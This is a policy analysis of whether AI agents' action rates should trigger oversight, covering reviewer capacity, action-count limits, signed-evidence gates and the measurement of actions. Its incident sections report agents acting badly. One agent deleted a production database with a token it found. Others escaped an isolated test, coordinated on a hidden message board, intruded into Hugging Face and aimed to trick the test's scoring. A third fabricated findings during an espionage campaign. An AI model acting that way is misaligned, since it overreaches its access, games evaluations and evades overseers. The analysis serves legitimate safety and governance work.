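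### How many people can check the agent?

If checking a refund takes two minutes, one person can check 30 an hour. To work out how many reviewers it needs, an operator multiplies the action rate by the share of actions it wants to check, then divides by the number of checks one person can do in an hour. Two people can check every refund at the normal rate. At 2,000 refunds an hour, checking all of them would take 67 people, and checking a 5% sample would take four.

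Sampling protects better against the large, correlated faults that fast agents can produce than against isolated mistakes. In the refund fault, where every refund is wrong, a 5% sample would on average include a bad one after about 20 refunds, or 36 seconds, and a reviewer could recognise it two minutes later. But if one refund in 10,000 is wrong for a separate reason, the sample will miss it 95% of the time.

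*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' total time. When the work exceeds that time, reviewers must skip items or check each less thoroughly. They miss V × p × (1 − d) errors, where p is the share of items with errors and d is the chance that reviewers detect an error. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong and two reviewers catch every error in the refunds they check. At 40 refunds an hour, they can check them all and miss nothing. At 2,000 an hour, they can check only 3%, and about 19 of the 20 wrong refunds get through.

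Naito calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites evidence from patent offices that examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, whose average validity is lower. Naito also calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. That calculation is for institutions such as patent offices, which can't control how much outsiders submit. A retailer can avoid overload by limiting how many agents it runs. But overload can also arrive much faster for a retailer, because launching another 49 agents takes far less time than hiring 65 reviewers.

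The figure of 30 checks an hour assumes that people pay attention, but Anthropic has published direct evidence that they often don't. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that rate alone doesn't show inattention, and the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

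Anthropic had a commercial reason to favour the automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But other research supports the general finding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make the command's effects clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

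A longer queue may make review even less careful. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team in which every minute spent on one item delays the others, so a busy reviewer looks closely only at items that seem especially risky. *GURU* (2026) describes a similar strain in robotics, citing field studies in which one person could supervise 100 robots but the workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that people who only monitor a system notice failures later, and that the time available to intervene is often a better predictor than experience of how well they take over.

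Supervising agents can also tire office workers. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 American workers and linked constant monitoring of AI tools to more errors. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those using AI said they had experienced this mental fatigue, and that people overseeing several agents were among those most at risk. The survey relied on workers' own accounts, so it can't show that supervision caused the errors.

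Human approval of every action may protect least when the action rate is highest, which is a problem for a simple tier system that treats it as the strictest form of oversight. Anthropic found that users rejected only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans its agent presented, which suggests that people are more useful reviewing a few larger decisions. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and having the operator slow the process, pause less important agents or add staff when the queue exceeds it. They also recommend planting known errors in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

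A trigger based on this advice would compare an agent's rate with the operator's capacity to review it. A retailer with two reviewers would reach its limit at 60 refunds an hour, while a bank with 100 reviewers could go up to 3,000. Such a trigger fits the argument better than one legal threshold for everyone, but the regulator would have to verify staffing and the quality of checks as well as the rate.

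AI reviewers could raise the limit, since they work at any hour and do not tire. Naito objects that someone must verify the verifier. This is a practical concern because models' errors are correlated, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation is substantially higher among accurate models and models from the same developer. Even a check that blocked 89% of bad refunds would let 220 an hour through during the fault, more than five times the agent's normal total. If the checker shared the agent's mistake, it might let nearly all of them through. Automated review is still likely to be better than a tired person approving everything, but losses would still need a limit.

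### Osogami's limit on autonomous action

The closest published proposal to an action-rate trigger is Osogami's limit on how many actions an agent may take in a row, in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025). Osogami argues that regulators should judge advanced agents by the extent to which they operate without human intervention. He mainly worries that an agent that can plan long-term might cause human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe through a series of individually harmless steps.

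Osogami accepts that training compute predicts the risks of most conventional language models fairly well, but notes that it leaves out the computation agents use after training. Osogami doubts that limiting this later computation would be enough, because researchers know less about how its effects scale and several operators may run the same agent in parallel without knowing about one another. Agents can also store results and reuse them later, so it is unclear where one run ends. If an agent keeps learning from its work, it also becomes harder to separate training from use.

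Actions are easier to define and record than the state of the world. Developers decide which actions an agent can take, and the agent can observe itself taking them, but nobody can observe the whole state of the world or list every condition that might lead to a catastrophe. Osogami therefore proposes judging the sequence of actions, whatever the starting conditions, whereas much earlier research on safe AI judges an action by the state of the world in which it occurs.

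The simplest version of the rule limits how many actions an agent may take in a row before it must consult a human. A sequence of actions is "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, sequences of T actions become acceptable and the agent may take them. If it behaves well at that length for long enough, regulators can treat sequences of T actions as strongly acceptable and allow T + 1.

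Osogami assumes that similar sequences of actions have similar risks. In this model, each sequence has an unknown risk score, and the highest acceptable score is zero. The score can't rise from one sequence to another by more than the distance between them, so if a known sequence scores −ε or lower, any sequence within a distance of ε must score zero or lower. For example, if distance is the difference in length and ε is 1, good evidence about sequences of up to 1,000 actions permits sequences of 1,001.

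The assumption is convenient but may be false. A retailer's account could cover 1,000 refunds and run out of money on the next one. The evidence would also be hard to collect. An agent with only ten possible actions has 10^20 possible sequences of twenty actions, so regulators would have to rely on a tiny sample. Osogami adds that an agent might behave well until a certain date and cause harm later, which would weaken the evidence further.

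For several agents working together, Osogami replaces the sequence with an action graph, which records how one agent's actions lead to another's. If a refund agent passes a case to a fraud agent, which then freezes an account, both agents' actions belong to the same graph. A graph of N actions becomes acceptable once graphs of N − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. A central controller could count the actions, but agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

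A developer or operator would file a description of the actions the agent may take alone, the maximum number it may take before human intervention, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The applicant would have to explain how it counts actions toward that maximum. Osogami suggests counting only those with tangible effects, such as requests to outside services, which is close to counting consequential actions. The regulator would decide whether to permit deployment, with different limits for different kinds of agent. An agent that could cause a catastrophe with a single action would not qualify.

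Osogami presents the proposal as a baseline for further research, to be used alongside training compute. It would not stop malicious operators from exploiting loopholes, although the law could punish them afterwards. It also leaves open which actions to count and how to ensure that an agent halts at its limit. Osogami acknowledges that the rule would slow the growth of agents' autonomy and intends this effect.

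The rule limits how many actions the agent can take between checks. With a limit of 100 refunds, the agent could lose at most 6,000 dollars before a check, whether it worked at its normal rate or at the rate of the fault. For this purpose, such a limit is better than a rate trigger because it works even if nobody notices that the agent has sped up.

The agent's speed then depends on how carefully its work is checked. One reviewer who examined all 100 refunds would need three hours and 20 minutes, so the agent would average fewer than 30 an hour. A reviewer who approved the next hundred at a glance would let it continue at almost 2,000 an hour. Osogami notes in the conclusion that agents can act much faster and on a larger scale than people, who often have time to correct mistakes before they grow. But the proposal sets no hourly limit, and fifty agents with separate tasks might each receive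 their own limit of 100, whereas a throughput rule would count their actions together.

Much of the filing would suit a rate trigger. An operator could declare which actions its agent takes, the highest rate it wants, and the agent's record at lower rates. A regulator might allow 200 refunds an hour after a good period at 100. This would help with planned growth, but the refund fault jumps from 40 an hour to 2,000, so the operator would also need an automatic limit. Osogami suggests that the agent could track its own actions and shut down at the limit. During the fault, the refund agent's own records show failed refunds, so the count would have to come from the payment system.

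## When does the rate say little about the danger?

An action rate is a poor guide to danger when a single action can do most of the damage, when harm builds up slowly, or when an agent works fast at something harmless. It also can't be measured until the agent has begun to act, which may be too late. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 test these objections: the deletion of a company database, an espionage campaign, and an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rate trigger would almost certainly have missed the first. It could have fired in the other two, but only if somebody had been counting the right actions. The main alternative is to ignore the rate and base oversight on the type of each action.

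### A database deleted in one call

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database (the live records a business depends on) of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a separate test environment. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, founder Jeremy Crane wrote that the deletion took about nine seconds and threw the business into chaos for 30 hours.

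Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. Abdelwahab describes the incident for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send one request to delete the storage volume. The token gave access to the whole account, far more than the task needed, and Railway's system carried out the request at once, as it would have for any other program. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, Crane said the same request deleted all the volume's backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway has since recovered all the data.

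This agent did its damage with one request, whereas Knight Capital's software made about 4 million trades. Averaged over an hour, the agent's rate would be one deletion an hour, far below a trigger set at 100. Averaged over nine seconds, it would be 400 an hour, but a single email sent in nine seconds would produce the same rate. Railway's account doesn't give an action count for the rest of the session. Even if the agent had been working quickly, a rate trigger could have helped only if the agent had happened to cross it before the deletion and somebody had then looked at what it was doing.

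A defender of rate triggers can reply that a faster agent reaches a rare disaster sooner, just as it reaches ordinary errors sooner. A regulator could therefore reasonably require high-throughput operators to check in advance what their agents can delete. But this argument concerns averages across many agents. The requirement could have protected PocketOS only if the company's throughput had already been high enough to trigger it.

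Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company's remedy was to extend this to requests from programs, whatever their rate. A deletion can still interrupt a business, but the owner can reverse it immediately. Abdelwahab describes the general aim as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. This protects against the first deletion of the day as well as the thousandth, whereas any rate threshold above one would miss the first. A rate trigger could give deletions a higher severity weight, but if a single deletion is enough to cross the threshold, the trigger is in effect a rule about deletions.

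### Harm at an ordinary pace

An agent can also do more damage slowly than quickly if nobody notices. Suppose one in every 40 of the retailer's refunds goes to a fraudster. The refund agent still issues 40 an hour, so a trigger at 100 an hour would never fire, and the retailer loses $60 an hour. After 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, it has lost $60,000, as much as it would lose in half an hour of the fault that makes every refund wrong. After a year it has lost about $526,000.

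The usual answer is that slow harm leaves time for ordinary checks, which is true as long as reviewers can recognise a bad refund. If they examine a random 5% of refunds, they have a 71% chance of seeing at least one fraudulent refund on the first day and a 97.5% chance within three days, by which time the retailer has lost about $4,300. On this view, a rate trigger needs to cover only harm that happens too fast for routine review to catch. But if every refund looks legitimate by itself, reviewers can check a larger sample and still find nothing.

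In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that relied on actions that looked legitimate by themselves. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The attackers split the work into small technical tasks and presented them as routine security testing. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

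At this campaign's peak, the agent made thousands of requests, at several operations a second. Even two a second would be 7,200 an hour, so a trigger on requests would almost certainly have fired at that point. We don't know whether it would have fired in time, because Anthropic didn't publish the total number of requests or the average rate, or say whether the peak came before or after the first break-in. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually led to its detection. This suggests that accumulated activity was a more useful signal than a short burst, although Anthropic doesn't describe the signal in detail.

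A trigger based on consequential actions might have done worse than one based on requests. Espionage is mostly finding and reading information, so an agent that read a million confidential records would have an action rate of zero until it copied them somewhere. To cover espionage, the rule would have to count access to sensitive data as consequential, though it could still ignore an agent looking up a kettle order. Raw activity would also have been an inaccurate measure of the harm, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work.

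People also approved the campaign's most important steps, including when to move from exploring a network to attacking it and which data to take. In one example, the agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to steal. An oversight tier that required human approval for such steps would have changed nothing, because the humans were the attackers. When the operator is malicious, someone else must count the agent's actions and respond. Here that was Anthropic, which could see the requests to its model and ban the accounts.

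### Ten thousand agents working on a proof

Speed can also be harmless. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that OpenAI had run about 10,000 agents for 88 hours that year to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The number of tool calls does not seem to be public, but if each agent made only one a minute, they would have made 600,000 an hour, 300 times the refund agent's rate during its fault. A trigger on tool calls would have put this project in the highest tier, above every refund agent and probably above the espionage campaign.

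A trigger that counted only consequential actions would avoid this problem, provided the agents worked in an isolated environment. Trying an argument, running a calculation and checking a proof are internal steps. The project's main effect on the outside world was a published proof, which people could examine for as long as they liked. The objection is therefore much stronger against a badly defined count than against action rates in general.

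Some work is fast and consequential without being dangerous. A warehouse agent might correct 5,000 stock figures an hour, and staff could reverse any of the changes. Suppose that among 10,000 agents, 500 exceed a threshold of 1,000 actions an hour because their work requires it, and five exceed it because of a fault. Only about 1% of the agents above the threshold would be faulty. If the next tier required a person to monitor each agent live, operators would spend nearly all their monitoring time on agents that were working properly, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

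Comparing each agent with its own normal rate would remove many of these false alarms. The warehouse agent would not trigger an alarm at 5,000 an hour, but a refund agent that went from 40 to 2,000 would. A relative threshold can miss an agent that has been dangerous from its first day, because that agent has no safe normal rate. It is also better at detecting faults than at identifying operators who should have permanently stronger oversight, so it suits an alarm more than a legal tier.

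An operator may also wrongly assume that agents are isolated. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which they were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, but an observer who counted only tool calls would have had trouble telling the test from a large mathematics project.

### Was the Hugging Face intrusion fast?

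METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of these joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system.

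Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, gives the daily totals, from the first action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July to the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Dividing each total by the hours covered gives the average rate for that day.

| Day in July 2026 | Actions | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 175 |
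| 10 | 1,135 | 47 |
| 11 | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 | 3,892 | 162 |
| 13 (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 79 |

These are low rates for such a serious incident. On 10 July, the whole group's average rate was barely higher than one ordinary refund agent's, and on the busiest day it equaled that of eight. If 700 agents shared that day's actions equally, each took about 11, or fewer than one every two hours. They certainly did not share the work equally, and Hugging Face's count leaves out much of what they did on OpenAI's systems, so some agents must have been much busier. OpenAI also redacted some quantitative detail from METR's report. Even so, a trigger applied to each agent separately could easily have missed most of those involved.

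The rate also depends on which actions are counted. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. It also quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that every destructive request the agent made to the cloud service was a simulation, which tests a command without carrying it out. A rule that counted only completed changes would have given a much lower rate than the one in the table. But failed attempts are evidence of what an agent is trying to do, so there is a reason for a safety rule to count them.

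Adding the agents' actions together would have helped. If OpenAI had set a trigger at 100 outside actions an hour across all the agents in the test, with a one-hour window, it would have fired on 9 July, when the average was 175 an hour. That was about two days before the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, on 11 July. A trigger at 200 an hour with a full-day window would not have fired until 11 July. That would probably have been too late, since the agents took under 13 hours to gain administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

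But nobody could have made this count at the time. Hugging Face assembled its total afterwards, from actions that the agents had spread over many short-lived computing environments. OpenAI had no reason to count outside actions by agents that it believed were isolated. For such agents, the right threshold is zero rather than 100 an hour, because even one successful connection to the internet shows that the isolation has failed, which is a more important warning than any rate measured later.

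### Warnings before the intrusion

The intrusion also had a long and mostly quiet beginning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first left a message for others on 12 May, 60 days before the secrets were exposed. An agent first reached the internet on 26 May, and agents gained administrator access to an internal software store on 26 June. A rate trigger would probably have missed each of these important steps because they were few and spread over six weeks.

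By 4 July, a week before the compromise of Hugging Face, sustained, heavy activity by the agents had made the software store unavailable. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the store, which also erased the message board. It then resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had created a new board. The outage was in effect an accidental rate trigger, and it came in time, but it failed to prevent the intrusion because the responders did not know what the activity meant. A different team had seen an agent use a message board in late May, but the leaders of the July response were not aware of its significance.

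An earlier alert also had no effect. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, so an earlier warning would have been of little use.

OpenAI has since changed how it handles the most severe alerts. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. At the average rate for 11 July, the agents would have taken about 160 more actions against Hugging Face in that time. Those actions could have done harm, but they are few compared with the thousands that followed. A rate trigger could have the same kind of default, so that agents are paused when responders are unsure, instead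 of being left to work for another day.

The alerts that eventually exposed the intrusion responded to what the agents were doing, not to their action rate. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that looked for connections between unusual events. noze reports that several of the company's security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had combined them or treated them as urgent enough. At OpenAI, an alert on 19 July concerned unusual requests related to identity and access. A modest number of strange requests was more informative than a large number of normal ones.

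OpenAI also believes that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. A trigger at 100 actions an hour benefits from hindsight in the same way if someone chooses the number after seeing the daily totals. Before the attack, OpenAI would have had to choose a threshold without knowing whether the danger would appear at 50 actions an hour or 5,000.

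The objection that a rate warns too late is therefore only partly right. A rate can give useful warning when an incident develops over several days, and an operator who declares an expected rate before launch can spot any excess immediately. But a low rate doesn't justify leaving an agent unchecked, because by the time the agent speeds up, it may have spent weeks gaining the access that makes its speed dangerous.

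### Evidence before each irreversible action

If the type of action matters more than the rate, an operator could control the dangerous types directly. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a detailed way to do this, modelled on professions such as medicine. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid licence and a patient's record, whether it is the first prescription of the day or the fiftieth, but nobody has to inspect the doctor's reasoning. Similarly, the agent could plan freely but would have no power to carry out certain high-risk actions by itself.

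The agent first tells a control system, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls a hub, what it wants to do. The hub gives the request a unique random number and lists the evidence required. The agent then collects a statement from each independent source, such as a licensing database. Each statement includes the request's number and an expiry time, and the source signs it with a cryptographic key that the agent does not have. The agent can therefore deliver the evidence but can't forge it, reuse it for a different request or use it after it expires.

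The hub checks the signatures, numbers and expiry times, confirms that nothing is missing, and applies a fixed rule to the facts. In one example, an agent may release new software only if the tests have passed, they cover at least 80% of the code, two people have approved it and a scan has found no serious security flaws. The hub blocks the action if any condition fails. Otherwise it either carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision in a log that outsiders can check for tampering.

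This would work well against the refund agent's retry loop. The retailer could require the order system to confirm the price and the payment system to confirm that it has not already refunded the order. If the agent then tried to repeat a refund that had already gone through, the payment system couldn't sign its statement and the hub would refuse the refund. A rate limit that halts the agent after 50 refunds would stop the loop only after the retailer had lost $3,000. If the payment system's statements also failed to arrive, the hub would refuse every refund. Customers would have to wait, but the retailer would keep its money.

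A hub is useful only if the agent has no other way to act. At PocketOS, the agent found a working token on the user's machine and sent its request through an old route that bypassed Railway's newer protections. The system that holds the database must itself require the evidence, because a rule inside the agent's software would not stop a request sent directly to the provider. The same applies to Hugging Face, where intruders used passwords and keys that its systems accepted as genuine.

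Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. Someone must decide which actions are high-risk, and the scheme does not cover the rest. A source can sign a false statement if its records are wrong or an attacker has taken its key. Facts can also change between the check and the action, although short expiry times reduce that risk. The paper presents a working prototype with examples from software and medicine but does not test whether agents can get around the scheme.

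Overhead is a further problem for fast agents. If each refund needs three signed statements, one agent working at the normal rate needs 120 an hour, and fifty such agents need 6,000. Computers can handle that number, but every statement adds delay and another service that can fail. Salfeld-Nebgen considers the overhead reasonable for high-stakes actions and possibly excessive for routine ones. Operators are therefore likely to exempt small, frequent actions, which are the ones most likely to cause harm through repetition.

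### When permitted actions add up

Checking actions one at a time does not reveal what they achieve together. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that an agent could divide a harmful goal into steps that each have the right evidence. Suppose the retailer allows refunds of up to $20 without requiring the customer to return the item. One such refund is harmless, but if an agent grants 3,000 refunds of $20 in a night to accounts controlled by the same person, the retailer loses $60,000 even though the agent never broke the rule.

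Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, calls this problem "tier laundering". Her framework sorts actions into four oversight tiers by how much harm they could do and how hard they are to reverse. In the lowest tier, the agent can act with only a log. In the second, it notifies a person who can revoke the action, and in the third, it needs approval first. In the highest, it may not act alone. Looking up an order is in the lowest tier, and issuing a refund is normally in the third. In her example of laundering, an agent reads a sensitive file once and then sends out its contents in 25 small requests. Each step belongs in one of the two lowest tiers, but together they are a data theft that belongs in one of the two highest.

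Her answer is to keep running totals over a sliding window, for example of changes made, messages sent outside the organisation and sensitive files read. If a total passes its threshold, the next action needs human approval even if it would normally need none. The system also raises the tier if recent actions match a known pattern of theft. The running totals are very close to a rate trigger, added to a system that starts with the type of action. With a threshold of ten outgoing requests an hour, an agent that sent all 25 within a few minutes would get ten through, and a person would have to approve the other 15.

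Bahidika has not tested this detector, but she applied a version of her tiers to 177 past incidents from a public database. She placed 41 in the highest tier, where an agent may not act alone, and argues that enforcing the tier would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in 26 of them. This is weak evidence about prevention, because she assigned the tiers partly by how much harm had occurred, which a person deciding beforehand whether to allow an action would not have known. She also estimated what the framework would have prevented as if the other 15 incidents were in the second tier, although her scoring rules put them in the highest.

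A sliding window, like any other rate, can also miss an agent that acts slowly. If the agent sent one request every ten minutes, it would make six an hour and never reach the threshold of ten, yet it would finish all 25 in about four hours. It might work at that pace because its task is slow, without trying to evade the threshold. A longer window would catch this case but still miss a slower one.

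Bahidika's "action budget" avoids this by limiting how much an agent may do in total before a person renews its permission, much like Osogami's limit on actions between checks. A budget of ten outgoing requests would stop the slow agent after the tenth. The person renewing the permission would catch the theft only if they looked at what the ten requests had done together.

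## Can an agent's action rate be measured?

An operator can usually measure how often its agent uses one particular tool, such as a payment system, because both the agent's software and the payment company keep records. Measuring all of an agent's consequential actions is much harder, because several companies may hold parts of the record, and their records often don't show which agent acted. People also need to agree on what counts as one action, because the choice of unit can change the count by a factor of thousands.

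### One refund, six counts

Suppose the refund agent makes six tool calls for the customer with the cracked kettle: four lookups, the refund and a reply. The model handles seven requests, one before each tool call and one to finish. The refund changes five records: the order, the payment, the stock list, the customer's account and the day's sales total. These figures are invented but plausible for an ordinary refund.

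| Unit | One refund | 40 refunds an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 3,000 | 120,000 |
| API requests to the model | 7 | 280 |
| Tool calls | 6 | 240 |
| Changed records | 5 | 200 |
| Consequential actions | 2 | 80 |
| Payment transactions | 1 | 40 |

On a normal day, a trigger set at 100 an hour would fire if it counted any of the first four units, but not if it counted consequential actions or payments. Some counts can also change even when the agent's effect on customers stays the same. If a developer combined the four lookups into one tool, the agent would make three tool calls per refund instead of six, and customers would get the same refunds.

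The number of actions an agent takes also depends on how it operates the computer. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of agents that use ordinary computer programs, found that most models needed fewer steps when they could call tools as well as work through the screen. An agent that issues a refund through a website might need 15 clicks and keystrokes, and only the last click pays the customer. A log might record all the clicks in the same way, so someone would have to work out from the screen which one issued the refund.

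A single command can also change thousands of records. If an agent cancels 8,000 open orders with one database command, that counts as one action if we count commands and 8,000 if we count orders. The number of orders is a much better measure of the harm. Databases commonly report how many rows a command changed, but usually only after it has run. The row count can also overstate the number of orders, since cancelling one order might change a dozen rows.

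The best unit for a legal trigger is probably an event that a customer or an auditor would recognise as separate, such as one cancelled order, one payment or one message to one recipient. An email to 10,000 people would count as 10,000 messages. Each kind of work would need its own definition of the unit, because a cancelled order and an edited line of code have little in common. A regulator could start with payments, where the unit is already fairly clear.

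### One burst, three rates

Suppose an agent takes 600 consequential actions in one minute and none for the rest of the day. Its rate is 600 a minute over that minute, 10 a minute over the hour and about 0.4 a minute over the day. All three figures are correct, but they have very different effects on a trigger set at 100 actions an hour. The last column below assumes that the operator updates a running count after every action.

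| Averaging window | Actions per minute | Actions per hour | When a trigger at 100 an hour fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 600 | 36,000 | At the second action, almost at once |
| One hour | 10 | 600 | At the 100th action, after 10 seconds |
| One day | 0.4 | 25 | Never, because it needs 2,400 actions |

With the one-hour window, the trigger fires as soon as the past hour contains 100 actions, which takes ten seconds in this burst. The one-minute window would warn the operator less than ten seconds sooner and, as the refund example showed, would cause many false alarms.

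A running count also detects bursts that span two clock hours. If the one-minute burst of 600 actions began 30 seconds before ten o'clock, a rule that counted each clock hour separately would record 300 actions before ten and 300 after, so a trigger at 400 an hour would miss it. A count over the previous 60 minutes would include all 600.

Operators need to record the time of each action so that an investigator can calculate the rate over any period. A daily total is not enough, because 600 actions could come from an agent that took 25 every hour or from one that took them all in a single hour. The oversight rule must also specify whether to record when an action is requested or when it is completed. If a payment system is down for three hours, 120 refund requests might wait in a queue and then go through together. The request times would show a steady 40 an hour, while the completion times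 would show a burst. Completion times are more useful for limiting losses, but request times are better for finding out whether the agent has changed its behaviour.

### Who can count the actions?

Four parties or systems could count an agent's actions: the company that provides the model, the software that runs the agent, a gateway (a program that checks or forwards the agent's requests to its tools), and the service that receives the action. Each would have different information about the same action, such as a refund.

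| Place of counting | What the records cover | What they miss | Who could check the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its models and the tool calls those models ask for | Whether a tool ran, and work by other providers' models | The operator, using its own logs |
| Software that runs the agent | Tool calls, results and approvals | Effects that the tool doesn't report back | An auditor with access to the operator's systems |
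| Gateway | Tool calls from every agent connected to it | Actions that go around it | An auditor, using the records of the services it connects to |
| Receiving service | Actions the service carried out | Actions elsewhere, and often the identity of the agent | The operator, a bank or an auditor |

A few model providers could count the actions of many agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, nearly all of which relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But nine of the 30 let customers choose between providers, so one operator's actions could be split among several providers' counts.

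Anthropic, a model provider, has no reliable way to link separate requests to its public API into one agent's session, so it's hard to calculate that agent's action rate. It can identify a tool call that orders a financial trade, but can't determine whether the trade went through or was simulated. A provider's count is therefore better for noticing unusual activity than for deciding an operator's legal duties.

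The harness, the software that runs the agent, usually has the fullest record because every tool request passes through it. Claude Code, for example, can export records that include a conversation identifier, the model and the tool name, according to Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software. Many products offer their customers less. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action records in 10 of 30 agents, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a rate limit. The companies behind those 12 may still keep logs internally.

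The operator often controls both the harness and its logs, so it could delete or change entries before an auditor sees them. An agent with enough access to the same computer might be able to change them too. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and verifiable. Sending each entry immediately to a separate company would make later changes easier to detect, but it would not reveal actions the software never logged.

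A gateway is a natural place to measure throughput because it can add up actions across many agents, even if they run on different models. It can also block an action before it happens. But it would miss a request that bypassed it, as the PocketOS deletion request would have.

The receiving service's records are the best evidence of what happened. In the refund fault, only the payment company's records show the loss, and an auditor could check them against bank statements. Comparing the payment company's records with the retailer's would also expose the fault.

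However, no single service records everything a company's agents do. If the retailer ran fifty agents and divided their refunds equally between two payment companies, each company would count 1,000 refunds an hour, and neither could tell from its own records that the retailer's throughput was 2,000. A regulator would need reports from both, or a gateway count from the retailer that it could check against the payment companies' records.

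The cost of monitoring also depends on what the operator needs to know. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that real-time monitoring can cost about as much as the agents themselves. Counting calls to a refund tool should be far cheaper, because ordinary software can do it without judging whether each refund is sensible. Monitoring costs more when an agent works through a web browser and the operator needs another model to interpret its clicks.

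### Models on private machines

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on their own computer, so no model provider receives the requests. The operator can also choose the harness, turn off its logs and avoid any gateway. Only the services that receive the agent's actions can then count them independently.

Outside companies can still count many of a private agent's actions that affect other people, because the agent needs a bank or payment company to move ordinary money and an email provider to reach most inboxes. These companies can't see changes to files on the operator's own computer, but such changes usually harm only the operator. An agent that attacks other people's computers directly is a more serious gap, because the victims might not keep good logs and each could count only a small share of its actions.

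Registration would help mainly with operators who are willing to cooperate. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an organisation already finds it hard to keep a central list of agents when its employees run them on their own computers. The first stage of Booth and colleagues' project excluded outside agents from untrusted sources and concentrated on agents inside businesses, where an organisation has more control. A regulator could therefore expect a reasonable count of agents from a retailer, but not from a criminal running an open-weight model at home.

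### Whose action was it?

An accurate count of actions is of limited use if nobody can trace the actions to an agent and an operator. Suppose fifty refund agents share one API key, a secret code that gives software access to a service, and the payment company records 2,000 refunds an hour from that one account. The throughput is correct, but the company can't tell whether all fifty agents are working normally or one has developed a fault.

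An agent's action rate is often hard to measure because agents share keys. NIST notes that a static API key doesn't prove identity, since any person or program that obtains it can use it. An operator could give every agent its own key, count the actions under each key to get each agent's action rate, and add the counts to get the throughput. This would work only if no agent could use another's key.

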